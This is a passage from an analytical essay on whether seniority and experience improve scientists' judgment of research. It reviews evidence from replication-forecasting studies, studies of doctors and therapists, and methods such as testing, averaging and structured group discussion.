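Marcoci and colleagues had predicted that the experienced group would do better. After discussion, experienced participants correctly classified 61% of claims and beginners 69%, where a correct estimate was one on the right side of 50%. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.034), but not when the team kept only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard. The paper's abstract gives these percentages alongside a non-significant difference in accuracy, but that result is for another measure, based on the distance between estimate and outcome, on which the groups scored 0.57 and 0.58.

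The share of claims classified correctly also depends on how one counts, and the experienced participants led only when the groups' estimates were pooled before discussion:

| | Experienced | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before discussion | 64% | 68% |
| Individuals, after discussion | 61% | 69% |
| Groups' pooled estimates, before discussion | 69% | 59% |
| Groups' pooled estimates, after discussion | 64% | 66% |

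None of these figures is impressive, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so someone could have been right about 66% of the time by predicting that every claim would replicate. The beginners were more optimistic than the experienced group, expecting 69% of the claims to replicate rather than 65%. Optimism helped here for the same reason that pessimism helped in the cancer study, so part of the beginners' lead may reflect their general optimism.

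The best evidence that experience helps comes from the 16 replications for which researchers had collected new data. The other 13 used existing data sets, although the forecasters had been asked about direct replications. On the new-data replications, the experienced groups classified 72% correctly and the beginners 63%, both before and after discussion. But only two groups of each kind judged each claim, so the difference is about three judgments out of 32.

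### What 29 replications can distinguish

The study collected hundreds of judgments, but they all concerned the same 29 claims. A forecaster who is right 65% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 48% to 82% on 29 claims, and an eight-point gap between two groups amounts to only two or three claims. The significant *p*-value also overstates the evidence, because the analysis treated people who had just discussed a claim together as if they had answered independently.

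If two judges differ by ten percentage points in true accuracy and give different answers on a quarter of claims, a study needs about 190 replications to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. This study had 29, which gave it a good chance of detecting a gap of about 30 points. Its results therefore make a very large advantage for experienced participants unlikely, but they provide little evidence about a moderate advantage for either group.

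Marcoci and colleagues formally tested whether the two groups were equivalent and concluded that their average accuracy on the distance measure differed by less than 0.05. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because two groups could score almost the same on this measure even if one were much better at telling good claims from bad. Someone who gave 70% to every claim that replicated and 60% to every claim that failed would have separated the two kinds of claim perfectly and scored 0.60, while someone who said 65% every time would have scored 0.55.

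The correlation between forecasts and replication outcomes was 0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners. With so few claims, the margin of error on each correlation is nearly 0.4 either way, so neither group showed a clear ability to pick out the claims that would replicate. Participants' quiz scores and earlier experience with research on research had little or no relationship to their accuracy.

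A simple rule based on *p*-values did at least as well as the people. A separate team had used it to set the opening prices for a prediction market, in which people bet on which claims would replicate. The rule considered only the original study's *p*-value. It assigned an 80% chance of replicating if the *p*-value was 0.001 or less, 40% if it was higher but no more than 0.01, and 30% otherwise. These prices classified 76% of the claims correctly, only three claims more than always predicting success, but their correlation with the outcomes was 0.47, which was unlikely to be chance.

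Experience did change people's estimates. Across all 100 claims, the experienced participants' estimates correlated at 0.68 with the final market prices, compared with 0.35 for the beginners'. Most of the market's traders were also graduate students or early-career researchers, so people with research training tended to agree about which claims were doubtful. Their agreement isn't evidence that they were right, because people can make the same errors, as they did in the button-pressing study.

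An earlier version of the paper, by Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), suggested that assessing some findings may not require expertise. The published version is more cautious and calls for research into who the right experts are. This caution better fits the evidence, which comes from only 29 claims.

### People without research training

If graduate students and undergraduates perform similarly, the difference may instead be between people with some training and people with none. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate about 27 well-known findings, using short descriptions in plain language. They were right 59% of the time, a little better than always predicting success, since 52% of the findings had replicated. Others in the study were also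 told how strong the original evidence was, with a verbal explanation such as "moderate", and were right 67% of the time.

More than half of these laypeople were first-year psychology students, so they weren't typical members of the public. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) tested 405 online workers, fewer than 2% of whom had a doctorate. The workers read the original abstract and part of the methods, without the results, for 89 of the studies in the early psychology project.

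They took the task seriously, correctly reporting the number of people in the study in 92% of responses. But on average they gave each of the 89 papers a more than 50% chance of replicating, and only 36 had replicated, so they were right about 40% of the papers. They were also poor at ranking the papers by how likely they were to replicate. The rank correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes was −0.18, which could be due to chance but makes it unlikely that they had much skill.

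The workers seem to have mistaken clarity for reliability. When they rated an abstract as very hard to understand, they gave the finding a 61% chance of replicating on average, and such findings replicated 52% of the time. When they rated an abstract as very clear, they gave the finding a 74% chance, but those findings replicated only 32% of the time.

Researchers had correctly predicted 58% of outcomes for papers from the same project, 18 percentage points more than the online workers. This is the largest gap in favour of training among these studies, but about 60% of the papers failed to replicate, so someone who predicted failure every time would have matched the researchers. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the psychologists' forecasts in that project did not significantly correlate with the results. The researchers may mainly have trusted published papers less than the online workers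 did, just as the high-h-index cancer researchers were less trusting than their colleagues.

Researchers did better on two later projects, getting 86% correct in one and 67% in the other. These figures are not directly comparable with the laypeople's 59%, although Hoogeveen and colleagues drew their 27 findings from the same two projects. The researchers' figures cover the full sets of studies and come from pooling many people's forecasts, which cancels out some individual mistakes. None of these studies gave professors, doctoral students and laypeople the same findings in the same format.

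Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why their online workers did worse than Hoogeveen's participants, including harder material, a set of studies with a lower replication rate, and the apparent rigour of real journal articles. Another possible reason is that the online workers never saw the results. Information about the strength of the evidence helped Hoogeveen's participants, and it was the only information the *p*-value rule used. If much of the skill in this task is reading the statistics properly, a student could learn it in a year or two, and thirty more years might add little. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested it directly.

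### The SCORE programme

The largest test of replication forecasts comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to assess the credibility of social and behavioural science. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes its main results, which drew on 3,900 papers from 62 journals. Teams tried to replicate findings from 164 of the papers and succeeded for 49% of them on the usual criterion. A success rate near half makes a good test of forecasters, because anyone who gave the same prediction every time would be right only about half the time.

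*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 of SCORE's papers, from repliCATS groups and from a prediction market with surveys, and compares them with 37 new replications. Both methods had an area under the curve of 0.76, where chance is 0.50. The market classified 73% of findings correctly and the groups 68%.

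This is better evidence of discernment than the cancer or COVID-19 studies provide, because the area under the curve doesn't depend on how optimistic forecasters are overall. If about half of the 37 replicated, the margin of error is roughly 0.16 either way, so the forecasts were almost certainly better than chance. People also did better than the automated systems that three teams in the programme built to predict replication, none of which was consistently effective.

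The main results for each method combine many people's judgments. They show that a crowd of mostly trained people can identify doubtful findings, but not whether its senior members did so better than the rest. SCORE also found that a paper's result on one test of credibility is only weakly related to its results on others, such as whether different analysts reach the same conclusion from the same data. A researcher who is good at predicting replications may therefore be no better than average at judging whether a paper's analysis is sound.

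## Why might experience fail to improve judgment?

Many scientists believe that people learn to judge research by doing research. For *Journal editors' perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* (2019), Glonti, Boutron and colleagues interviewed 56 editors of biomedical journals, most of them editors-in-chief. "You learn by doing," one said, adding that someone with 200 published articles would normally be a good reviewer too and that "if you are a bad author of manuscripts then you are a bad reviewer". All the editors said they had learned to review without training.

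They also suggested how the learning happens. Productive authors see a lot of criticism because they read the reviews of their own manuscripts. Some journals send every reviewer the editor's decision and the other reviewers' comments, which one editor called a form of training.

Several editors disagreed. One said that junior faculty and postdocs "often write the best reviews because they tend to be insecure" and take great care. Others thought that time and hands-on experience with a paper's methods mattered more than a long publication list. Interviews can't settle who is right, but the belief in learning by doing has some basis, because people in some occupations do learn that way.

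### When practice teaches

Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but found that they mostly agreed (*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Both accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a stored memory that supplies the answer. Chess masters are thought to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Experienced nurses in one intensive care unit could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

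This kind of learning needs a regular environment, in which the available cues are reliably related to what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses had both, because infections cause early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but has no reliable cues, since any public sign that a share will rise should already be reflected in its price. An environment can be regular even if individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players often lose good bets, but good bets win more often over many hands, so players can learn to recognise them.

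Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein call environments where this happens "wicked", a term they borrow from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. His best example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

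Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers. The successful groups tend to judge things that don't change during the assessment, face similar problems repeatedly, and find out whether they were right. Most of the others have to predict what people will do.

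Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their jobs and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

Lists like these depend on what researchers compare experts with. Clinicians can be more accurate than novices but less accurate than a simple formula, so researchers might disagree about whether to call them experts or failures. The relevant comparison for whether experience helps is with people who have less of it.

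Even good feedback may not improve people's judgment if they do nothing with it. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson distinguished deliberate practice, in which someone works on a particular weakness, checks the result and tries again, from simply doing a job for a long time. A violinist who plays the same dances at weddings every Saturday, without working on difficult passages, may be no better after twenty years than after five.

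### A reviewer and an experimenter

A scientist who reviews manuscripts works in an environment that is at least partly regular. A badly randomised trial gives untrustworthy results whoever runs it, and forecasters in the SCORE programme did much better than chance at predicting which findings would replicate, so papers must contain useful signs. In this respect, reviewing is easier to learn than picking stocks.

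Experience may fail to improve scientists' judgment because they get little feedback, and it comes late. Suppose a scientist reviews ten papers a year for twenty years, and other researchers later carefully repeat one in fifty of the studies. Only four of her 200 verdicts will be independently tested, probably years after she has forgotten the paper.

Instead, she usually sees the editor's decision, which her own report helped to produce. If she wrongly recommends rejecting a good paper and the editor agrees, the decision seems to confirm her judgment, much as the typhoid cases seemed to confirm the doctor's hunches. Agreeing with the editor also doesn't mean she is right. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, how often reviewers agreed with editors was a poor predictor of whether they would spot planted flaws.

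The other reviewers' reports are more useful, because one of them may list a fault she missed. But they include only the faults that somebody noticed, and nobody tells her which objections were correct. Reading them may mostly teach her to judge papers the way her colleagues do. She also can't use deliberate practice to correct a weakness she doesn't know about. The trials that sent reviewers their editors' scores did not fix this, because a score of 3 doesn't show a reviewer which error she overlooked.

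A cell biologist who gets a result from his own experiments every month will see 240 in twenty years, compared with the reviewer's four. The results come quickly but aren't always clear. When a cell culture dies, the hypothesis may be wrong or the culture may be contaminated, and a small experiment can succeed by luck. He also learns less if he never writes down what he expected, because it is easy to believe afterwards that he saw the result coming. Still, his conditions for learning are far better than the reviewer's, and he should learn which techniques fail and how often a promising first result fails to replicate.

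A scientist's skill at judging their own kind of experiment may not extend to other kinds. When they review a clinical trial, they are doing a different task, on which they have had little feedback. Kahneman and Klein think this encourages overconfidence, because success at one task makes people trust their judgment on related ones.

The cancer researchers who forecast replications fit this account, because they were far too optimistic despite their long publication records. This is possibly because scientists learn about other people's experiments from journals, which publish successes more readily than failures. Reading more papers would then strengthen the mistaken belief that most ideas work. This might also help explain why specialists were most optimistic about their own topics.

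Experience can also fail to correct poor statistical judgment. In 1969, Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would use in realistic studies. The experts relied on intuition, chose poorly, and ignored rules they knew. Ordinary research might not correct this, because an experiment that fails for lack of participants looks much like one that fails because the idea was wrong.

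### Doctors

Medicine has the most evidence on years of practice. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles with 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered research published after their search ended.

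| Performance with more years in practice | Studies up to June 2004 (62 evaluations) | June 2004 to November 2020 (63 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| Better, on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Worse, on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | Not listed separately |

The earlier studies are most convincing about doctors' knowledge. All twelve that tested it found that doctors who were older or had practised longer knew less. In a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in drugs that randomised trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in a drug that trials had discredited.

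A doctor can't easily correct mistaken beliefs about a treatment from experience. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%, and a doctor treats 50 eligible patients a year. He would expect five deaths without the drug and four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation, so he needs to read the trials. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors acquire their "toolkits" during training and may not update them regularly.

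The strongest of their studies on patients' outcomes followed 39,007 patients hospitalized with heart attacks. Deaths rose by 0.5% for each year since the treating doctor had graduated. If that is a relative increase, patients of a doctor who graduated thirty years ago would have a death rate about 16% higher than similar patients of a new graduate. But the margin of error is about as large as the yearly rise, so the rise is barely distinguishable from chance. MDLinx's *Are older doctors wiser?*, an article for physicians, describes a study with a similar pattern, in which 10.8% of patients died under doctors younger than 40 and 12.1% under doctors aged 60 or over. According to the article, treating many patients may reduce the difference.

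These studies measured knowledge and adherence to guidelines more than judgment. Choudhry and colleagues note that experienced doctors may be better at diagnosis or at handling complex cases, but researchers had not rigorously assessed these skills. Studies that found no link with age may also have gone unpublished.

Unlike the earlier studies, the later ones had more positive than negative results. Choudhry and colleagues had suggested that their results might reflect a generation of doctors who trained before evidence-based medicine became standard. If so, the gap would shrink as younger doctors aged. The change in the table fits this explanation, but the two reviews also covered different mixtures of studies and outcomes. In the later review, experience was most clearly associated with safer care, particularly in surgery.

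Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found a similar split. Across 14 studies of surgeons, patients of older surgeons were generally less likely to die, while three studies of medical care gave some evidence that patients of younger doctors were less likely to die. The feedback theory could explain this, since a surgeon often sees a mistake within hours, whereas a physician who prescribes the wrong preventive drug may never find out. But the evidence is weak, because all 17 studies were observational, seven had a severe or critical risk of bias, and surgeons with bad results may have stopped operating before they grew old. Surgery also depends on manual skill, which may improve with practice even if judgment doesn't.

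### Therapists and political experts

Psychologists who assess patients seldom learn whether they were right, and they gain little from experience. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more clinical or educational experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53% of the time. An update covering 6,685 clinicians in more recent studies found an advantage of 0.16 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.26). Experience therefore probably helps, but much too little to justify choosing a clinician by years of service.

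Most of this research compares different people, so therapists who had practised for longer may have differed in other ways. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed the same 170 therapists as they treated 6,591 patients. On average, the therapists' results did not improve as they gained experience. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis with other therapists and also largely found no association between experience and results.

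The average therapist in the American study had only 4.7 years of data, which is too short to rule out slow improvement over a career. The patients' progress also depended on many things besides the therapist, such as a new job or a divorce. Lack of feedback could plausibly explain the flat results, as the study's team noted in an article for the Society of Clinical Psychology. Another 2016 study, by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, followed therapists who had a clearer system of informative feedback, and suggested that therapists can improve with experience. But it did not randomly assign feedback, so something else about those therapists may have helped.

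The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years collecting long-term forecasts from highly educated and experienced experts on politics and economics. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. They note that the twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, and question whether anyone can know how.

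The equal scores alone don't prove that, because both groups might have missed signs that a better-trained forecaster could have used. In any case, the explanation doesn't apply to judging research, where the SCORE results show that useful signs exist.

### Could the studies have missed a real benefit?

Experience may improve judgment, but the studies may have been poorly suited to detecting the effect. Almost everyone in them was already a trained scientist, so the comparisons leave out the untrained people needed to show how much training and practice matter.

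Suppose a person's score on a test of judgment follows this rule:

score = 50 + 0.5 × years of experience + everything else

Each year adds half a point, and everything else (talent, mood, luck) varies with a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher tests people spread evenly from complete beginners to those with 40 years of experience, the standard deviation of experience is 11.5 years. Experience then contributes a spread of 0.5 × 11.5, or about 5.8 points, and the correlation between experience and score is

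5.8 / √(5.8² + 10²) = 0.50.

Now suppose the researcher tests only people with 10 to 20 years. The standard deviation of experience falls to 2.9 years, its contribution falls to 1.4 points, and the correlation becomes

1.4 / √(1.4² + 10²) = 0.14.

Each year of experience still adds exactly half a point in the narrow group, but experience explains only 2% of the variation there, compared with 25% in the full group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the link, the researcher would need about 30 people in the full group and about 380 in the narrow group.

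Noisy scoring also makes a real correlation harder to detect. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, so if a single editor's rating has a reliability of 0.44, a true correlation of 0.14 would appear as about 0.09. Detecting that would take roughly 870 people. When Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann adjusted earlier studies of human judgment for flaws in measurement, their estimates of people's accuracy went up.

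A narrow range of experience and noisy scores can hide a real benefit, but they don't systematically make it look like harm. In the example, they leave the gain per year unchanged as long as the noise doesn't bias the scores, so a large enough study of the narrow group would still find a gain of half a point a year. The argument is therefore weaker against studies that report a precise estimate near or below zero.

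If poor judges leave science throughout their careers, older scientists should look better than younger ones even if nobody learns anything. People who believe in experience point to these departures because they would also make everyone who remains look alike. Suppose ten newcomers have scores from 41 to 50, averaging 45.5. If the five lowest leave over the next decade, the rest will average 48, which is 2.5 points above the next group of newcomers. Journals that drop their weakest reviewers give veterans the same advantage, yet veterans don't get higher ratings. Selection could hide a benefit of experience only if the *best* judges left. That is possible, since the most sought-after professors can turn down reviewing and surveys, and a larger share of full professors than of assistant professors declined the button-pressing survey.

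People may improve quickly at first and then stop. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, one study found that emergency doctors with more than 1.5 years of experience made fewer errors, and that age made no difference. One of the studies in Choudhry's review found that doctors performed best six to 15 years into practice. In an experiment reported in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, experts picked out fewer but more useful pieces of information than novices and judged more accurately. If scientists follow a similar curve, most of their improvement comes during their doctorates, before the period that studies of professors and journal reviewers cover.

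### Which explanation fits which result?

The idea that the gains come early fits the contrast between trained and untrained people. Researchers predicted replications in the early psychology project better than online workers did, and academics were better at judging the overall level of the button-pressing results. But much of both advantages may come from greater care and general scepticism, so the results suggest that a few years of training help but don't show how much.

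Range restriction doesn't explain why professors predicted no better than junior academics in the button-pressing study, because the forecasters ranged from doctoral students to full professors. Lack of feedback is a better explanation. Behavioural economists rarely write down a forecast for someone else's experiment and compare it with the result, so thirty years in the field may include little practice at forecasting. Ericsson's distinction between experience and deliberate practice also fits the results from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where repeat forecasters were more accurate only if they belonged to the motivated panel.

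The study of COVID-19 claims had only 29 usable replications, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Its result can be explained without a theory of expertise.

Neither a lack of feedback nor noise accounts well for the 14-year decline in reviewers' ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. A lack of feedback would stop people improving but wouldn't obviously make them worse, and noise would obscure a trend but not reverse it. Outdated knowledge fits better, since doctors in Choudhry's review knew less the longer ago they had trained. Lost motivation also fits better. Older reviewers may also have received lower ratings because they wrote shorter reports.

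The feedback theory is too easy to apply after the fact, because someone can attribute any bad performance by experienced people to poor feedback and any good performance to good feedback. If older surgeons had done worse than younger ones, for instance, someone could have blamed poor feedback, since patients often die for reasons unrelated to the operation. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under certain conditions, but that consensus comes mostly from comparing occupations that differ in many ways besides feedback. The theory is a good explanation of scientists' judgment, but nobody has properly tested it by giving one group of reviewers years of accurate feedback on their verdicts and withholding it from another.

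## How can good judges be found if rank does not identify them?

Scientists get little feedback on their judgment, so rank and years of service are poor guides to its quality. An editor or funding agency can instead test people on questions with known answers, average several people's judgments, or have a group discuss a question under fixed rules. The evidence is strongest for averaging, which also does not require identifying the good judges first.

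### Testing forecasters

In their button-pressing study, DellaVigna and Pope treated each person's forecast for the 4-cent treatment as a one-question test. Forecasters could work out a good answer from the three scores they had already seen. The economists then checked whether people who did well on this test also forecast the other 14 treatments well.

If one person's 4-cent forecast was 100 points closer to the truth than another's, that person's other forecasts were also closer, by an average of 31 points among online workers, 24 among students and 10 among academics. The economists tried eight different treatments or groups of treatments as tests. Among students and online workers, accuracy on each of the eight predicted accuracy on the rest, and among academics this was true of six.

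Next, they tried to identify the best forecasters in advance. They used nine-tenths of the people in a group to estimate how much weight to give the 4-cent error and other information, such as time spent and confidence. They used those weights to predict the accuracy of the remaining tenth, then repeated the process with a different tenth left out each time until everyone had a prediction. The table shows the average absolute error, excluding the 4-cent treatment, for the fifth of each group predicted to be most accurate.

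| Group | Everyone | Best fifth, chosen with the 4-cent test | Best fifth, chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 175 | 173 | 175 |
| PhD, undergraduate and MBA students | 189 | 150 | 163 |
| Online workers | 272 | 184 | 223 |

The chosen students' errors were 25 points smaller than the average academic's, an improvement of roughly 15%. The chosen online workers were almost as accurate as the academics. But choosing among the academics did not clearly improve accuracy.

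One question is a poor test for academics because their accuracy varied less from person to person. Academics' errors on the 4-cent question correlated at only about 0.09 with their errors on another treatment, compared with 0.29 in the other groups. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test would need about 40 forecasts to measure academics' accuracy with a reliability of 0.8, but only about ten for the others. A long test might therefore identify the best forecasters among professors, but this study didn't try one.

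The 4-cent test was also much better at identifying people who predicted the overall level accurately than people who predicted the order accurately. Among students and online workers, a forecast on the test that was 100 points closer to the truth went with a rank-order correlation only 0.02 to 0.03 higher, and academics showed no clear gain. A laboratory head choosing which of three experiments to fund should therefore test advisers on ranking.

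All of these forecasts concerned one task, so the results don't show that someone who is good at forecasting button-pressing would be good at assessing grant proposals. But they match the results of the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts about national security and found that accuracy on some questions identified good forecasters better than their backgrounds did. Short courses in forecasting have also raised accuracy in tournaments of this kind.

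### Testing reviewers

A conference can test potential reviewers by asking them to write a review. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) did this for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. They invited master's and junior PhD students, mostly from five American universities, to each review one of 19 papers that had no public reviews. The team chose 52 of the 134 people who sent in a review, based on assessments by the papers' authors, the team itself and an outside specialist. The assessors didn't know the candidates' publication records or reviewing experience.

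Those qualifications hardly differed between the people who passed and the whole group. Of all 134 candidates, 36% had reviewed before, compared with 37% of the 52 who passed. The conference usually required volunteers to have two papers at leading venues and to have reviewed for one. That standard would have excluded 87% of all candidates and 88% of those who passed.

The 52 novices then reviewed real submissions alongside 3,012 regular reviewers. They could ask a senior researcher questions and received examples of how to do parts of the job, such as leading a discussion. The organisers also sent them extra reminders and asked them to fix common problems in their first drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half the work of one meta-reviewer.

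Meta-reviewers rated the reviews from 1 (failed to meet expectations) to 3 (exceeded them) without knowing which group each reviewer belonged to. The novices averaged 2.26, higher than both the regular reviewers as a whole (2.08) and the regular reviewers whom the organisers had invited for their experience, past reviewing or a personal recommendation (2.11).

The experiment can't separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring, because the organisers offered mentoring to everyone they selected. The trial of mentoring at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found little benefit, which makes selection the more likely cause, but that trial was small. To separate the two, a conference could mentor a random half of the people who pass the test. It would also need to admit some candidates regardless of test results, to see whether those who pass write better reviews.

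Such an experiment would have to be larger. The published margins imply that the novices' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.51. By the formula used earlier for the mentoring trial, detecting a difference of 0.18 would require 15.7 × (0.51/0.18)², or about 126 rated reviews in each group. The 52 novices had only 111 rated reviews between them.

The novices also had easier working conditions. They reviewed three papers each, while regular reviewers averaged 5.4, and they had asked for 99% of their papers, compared with 88% for regular reviewers. Most were reviewing for a major conference for the first time, and an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 found that first-time reviewers wrote somewhat better reviews than others. The novices' reviews were also about two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the meta-reviewers, as padding did in the NeurIPS trial.

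A conference could adopt the whole package without knowing which part works, but it would be harder to give everyone a favourite paper and a light load with the several hundred novices that Stelmakh and colleagues hope to include. They suggest keeping experienced reviewers to judge a paper's wider importance while junior ones check technical details such as proofs, though their experiment didn't test this division of labour.

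### Averaging several people's judgments

Averaging helped much more than testing did in the button-pressing study. DellaVigna and Pope repeatedly drew groups of academics at random and averaged each group's forecasts. A single academic missed by 169 points on average, a group of five by 114, a group of 20 by 99, and all 208 together by 93. Groups of five thus achieved more than 70% of the improvement gained by averaging all 208. Averaging also raised the rank-order correlation, from 0.42 for one academic to 0.65 for five and 0.83 for all 208.

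Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose a treatment's true score is 1,900 and five people guess 1,700, 1,800, 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100. They miss by 120 points on average, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. Now suppose all five have read the same misleading paper and each guesses 150 points lower as a result. Their average is then 150 points too low, and asking more people who have read the same paper won't fix it.

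The economists' model of forecasting errors shows how far this process can go. Among academics, the errors that differed from person to person had a standard deviation of about 191 points, and the errors they shared on a given treatment had one of 107. Ignoring a small tendency of academics to guess low overall, the typical error when *n* academics are averaged is

√(107² + 191²/*n*).

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows:

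| Academics averaged | Individual errors left (191/√*n*) | Typical error including shared errors | Average absolute error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 219 | 169 |
| 5 | 85 | 137 | 114 |
| 20 | 43 | 115 | 99 |
| 208 | 13 | 108 | 93 |

The numbers in the last column are lower because an average distance is usually smaller than a standard deviation, but they fall in much the same way. If the academics had shared no errors, averaging all 208 would have left a typical error of only 13 points.

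Many of the online workers guessed too low, and averaging did not remove this shared error. The average forecast of all 762 missed by 147 points, which is worse than the average of five academics. However, the workers' average put the treatments in almost the right order, with a rank-order correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics' average.

Testing and averaging also work together. When the economists averaged the guesses of only the best fifth of the online workers, the error fell to 67 points, compared with 95 for all academics on the same treatments. The best fifth of the students did about as well, at 69. The test removed many people who had guessed far too low, and averaging reduced the remaining individual errors.

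Only 4% of academics forecast better than their group's average over all 15 treatments. In seven of the treatments, most academics beat the average, but different people did so each time. Someone who follows the colleague who was right last time will therefore usually do worse than someone who averages the group's forecasts, unless that colleague has a long record of being right.

### Structured discussion

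Averaging doesn't let people learn from each other, and one member of a group may have noticed a flaw that the others missed. An ordinary meeting would bring this out, but a confident or senior member might sway everyone else. The repliCATS project tries to avoid this with a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used it as follows:

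1. Each person reads a summary of a published finding and its main statistics, with a link to the full paper.
2. Working alone, each person gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate for the probability that the finding will replicate, and writes down the reasons. Asking for limits should reduce overconfidence.
3. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons without names. A facilitator then leads a discussion and encourages a range of opinions.
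4. Each person privately makes a new estimate. The group doesn't have to agree.
5. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Each finding took about half an hour, split between private reading and discussion. The team tested the procedure on 25 people in five groups, who all assessed the same 25 findings over two days. Other researchers had already tried to replicate these findings in studies large enough to give fairly clear answers. The participants' average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports the same accuracy and an area under the curve of 0.94.

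These figures are probably too optimistic. The test covered only 25 findings, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The replication results were also already public. The team left out ten findings that had attracted media attention and asked participants not to join a discussion if they were sure they knew the outcome, but a few written comments still suggested prior knowledge. On SCORE's new replications, repliCATS groups scored lower on both measures, at 68% and 0.76. Those scores are a better guide to how the procedure performs when nobody can know the answer.

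The discussions made individual participants more accurate. Their Brier scores initially ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25 and improved by an average of 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.04). Of the 25 participants, 20 improved. Of the 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same.

But individuals can improve without the group learning anything. Suppose five people give a finding probabilities of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and it replicates. Their average Brier score is 0.18. If each person then moves halfway towards the group's average of 60%, the average score improves to 0.165, although the group's combined estimate hasn't changed. Averaging the first estimates would have given a score of 0.16 without any discussion.

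Discussion is worth the extra time only if it improves the combined estimate, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the study of COVID-19 claims, which used a similar procedure, discussion made the beginners' pooled estimates more accurate and the experienced groups' less accurate, but both changes amounted to only a few claims. The written reasons may still help an editor or a replication team by showing which parts of a study people doubt.

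### Can a questionnaire find the good judges?

Wintle's team found that participants' education, publications and career stage did not predict their accuracy. The team notes that *Expert status and performance* (2011), by Mark Burgman and colleagues, also found no link between such markers and accuracy. The new result adds little about seniority, though, because only two of the 25 participants were mid-career or senior. And a study of 25 people would probably miss a true correlation weaker than about 0.4.

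Knowledge of statistics looked more promising. People who scored higher on the statistics part of a quiz made smaller errors after discussion (correlation −0.52). People who had taken more statistics courses, or who had pre-registered a study (publicly recorded its plan in advance), were also more accurate before discussion. But the team examined many characteristics, so some links would probably appear by chance. The larger COVID-19 study found little or no relationship between quiz scores and accuracy, so a quiz isn't yet a dependable way to choose judges.

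When people were more confident about a finding, giving a narrower range between their lower and upper limits, their best estimate for it tended to be more accurate. But people whose ranges were narrower on average were no more accurate than others. An organiser might therefore give more weight to a person's more confident estimates, but shouldn't choose a person for being confident.

### Judgments that nobody can score

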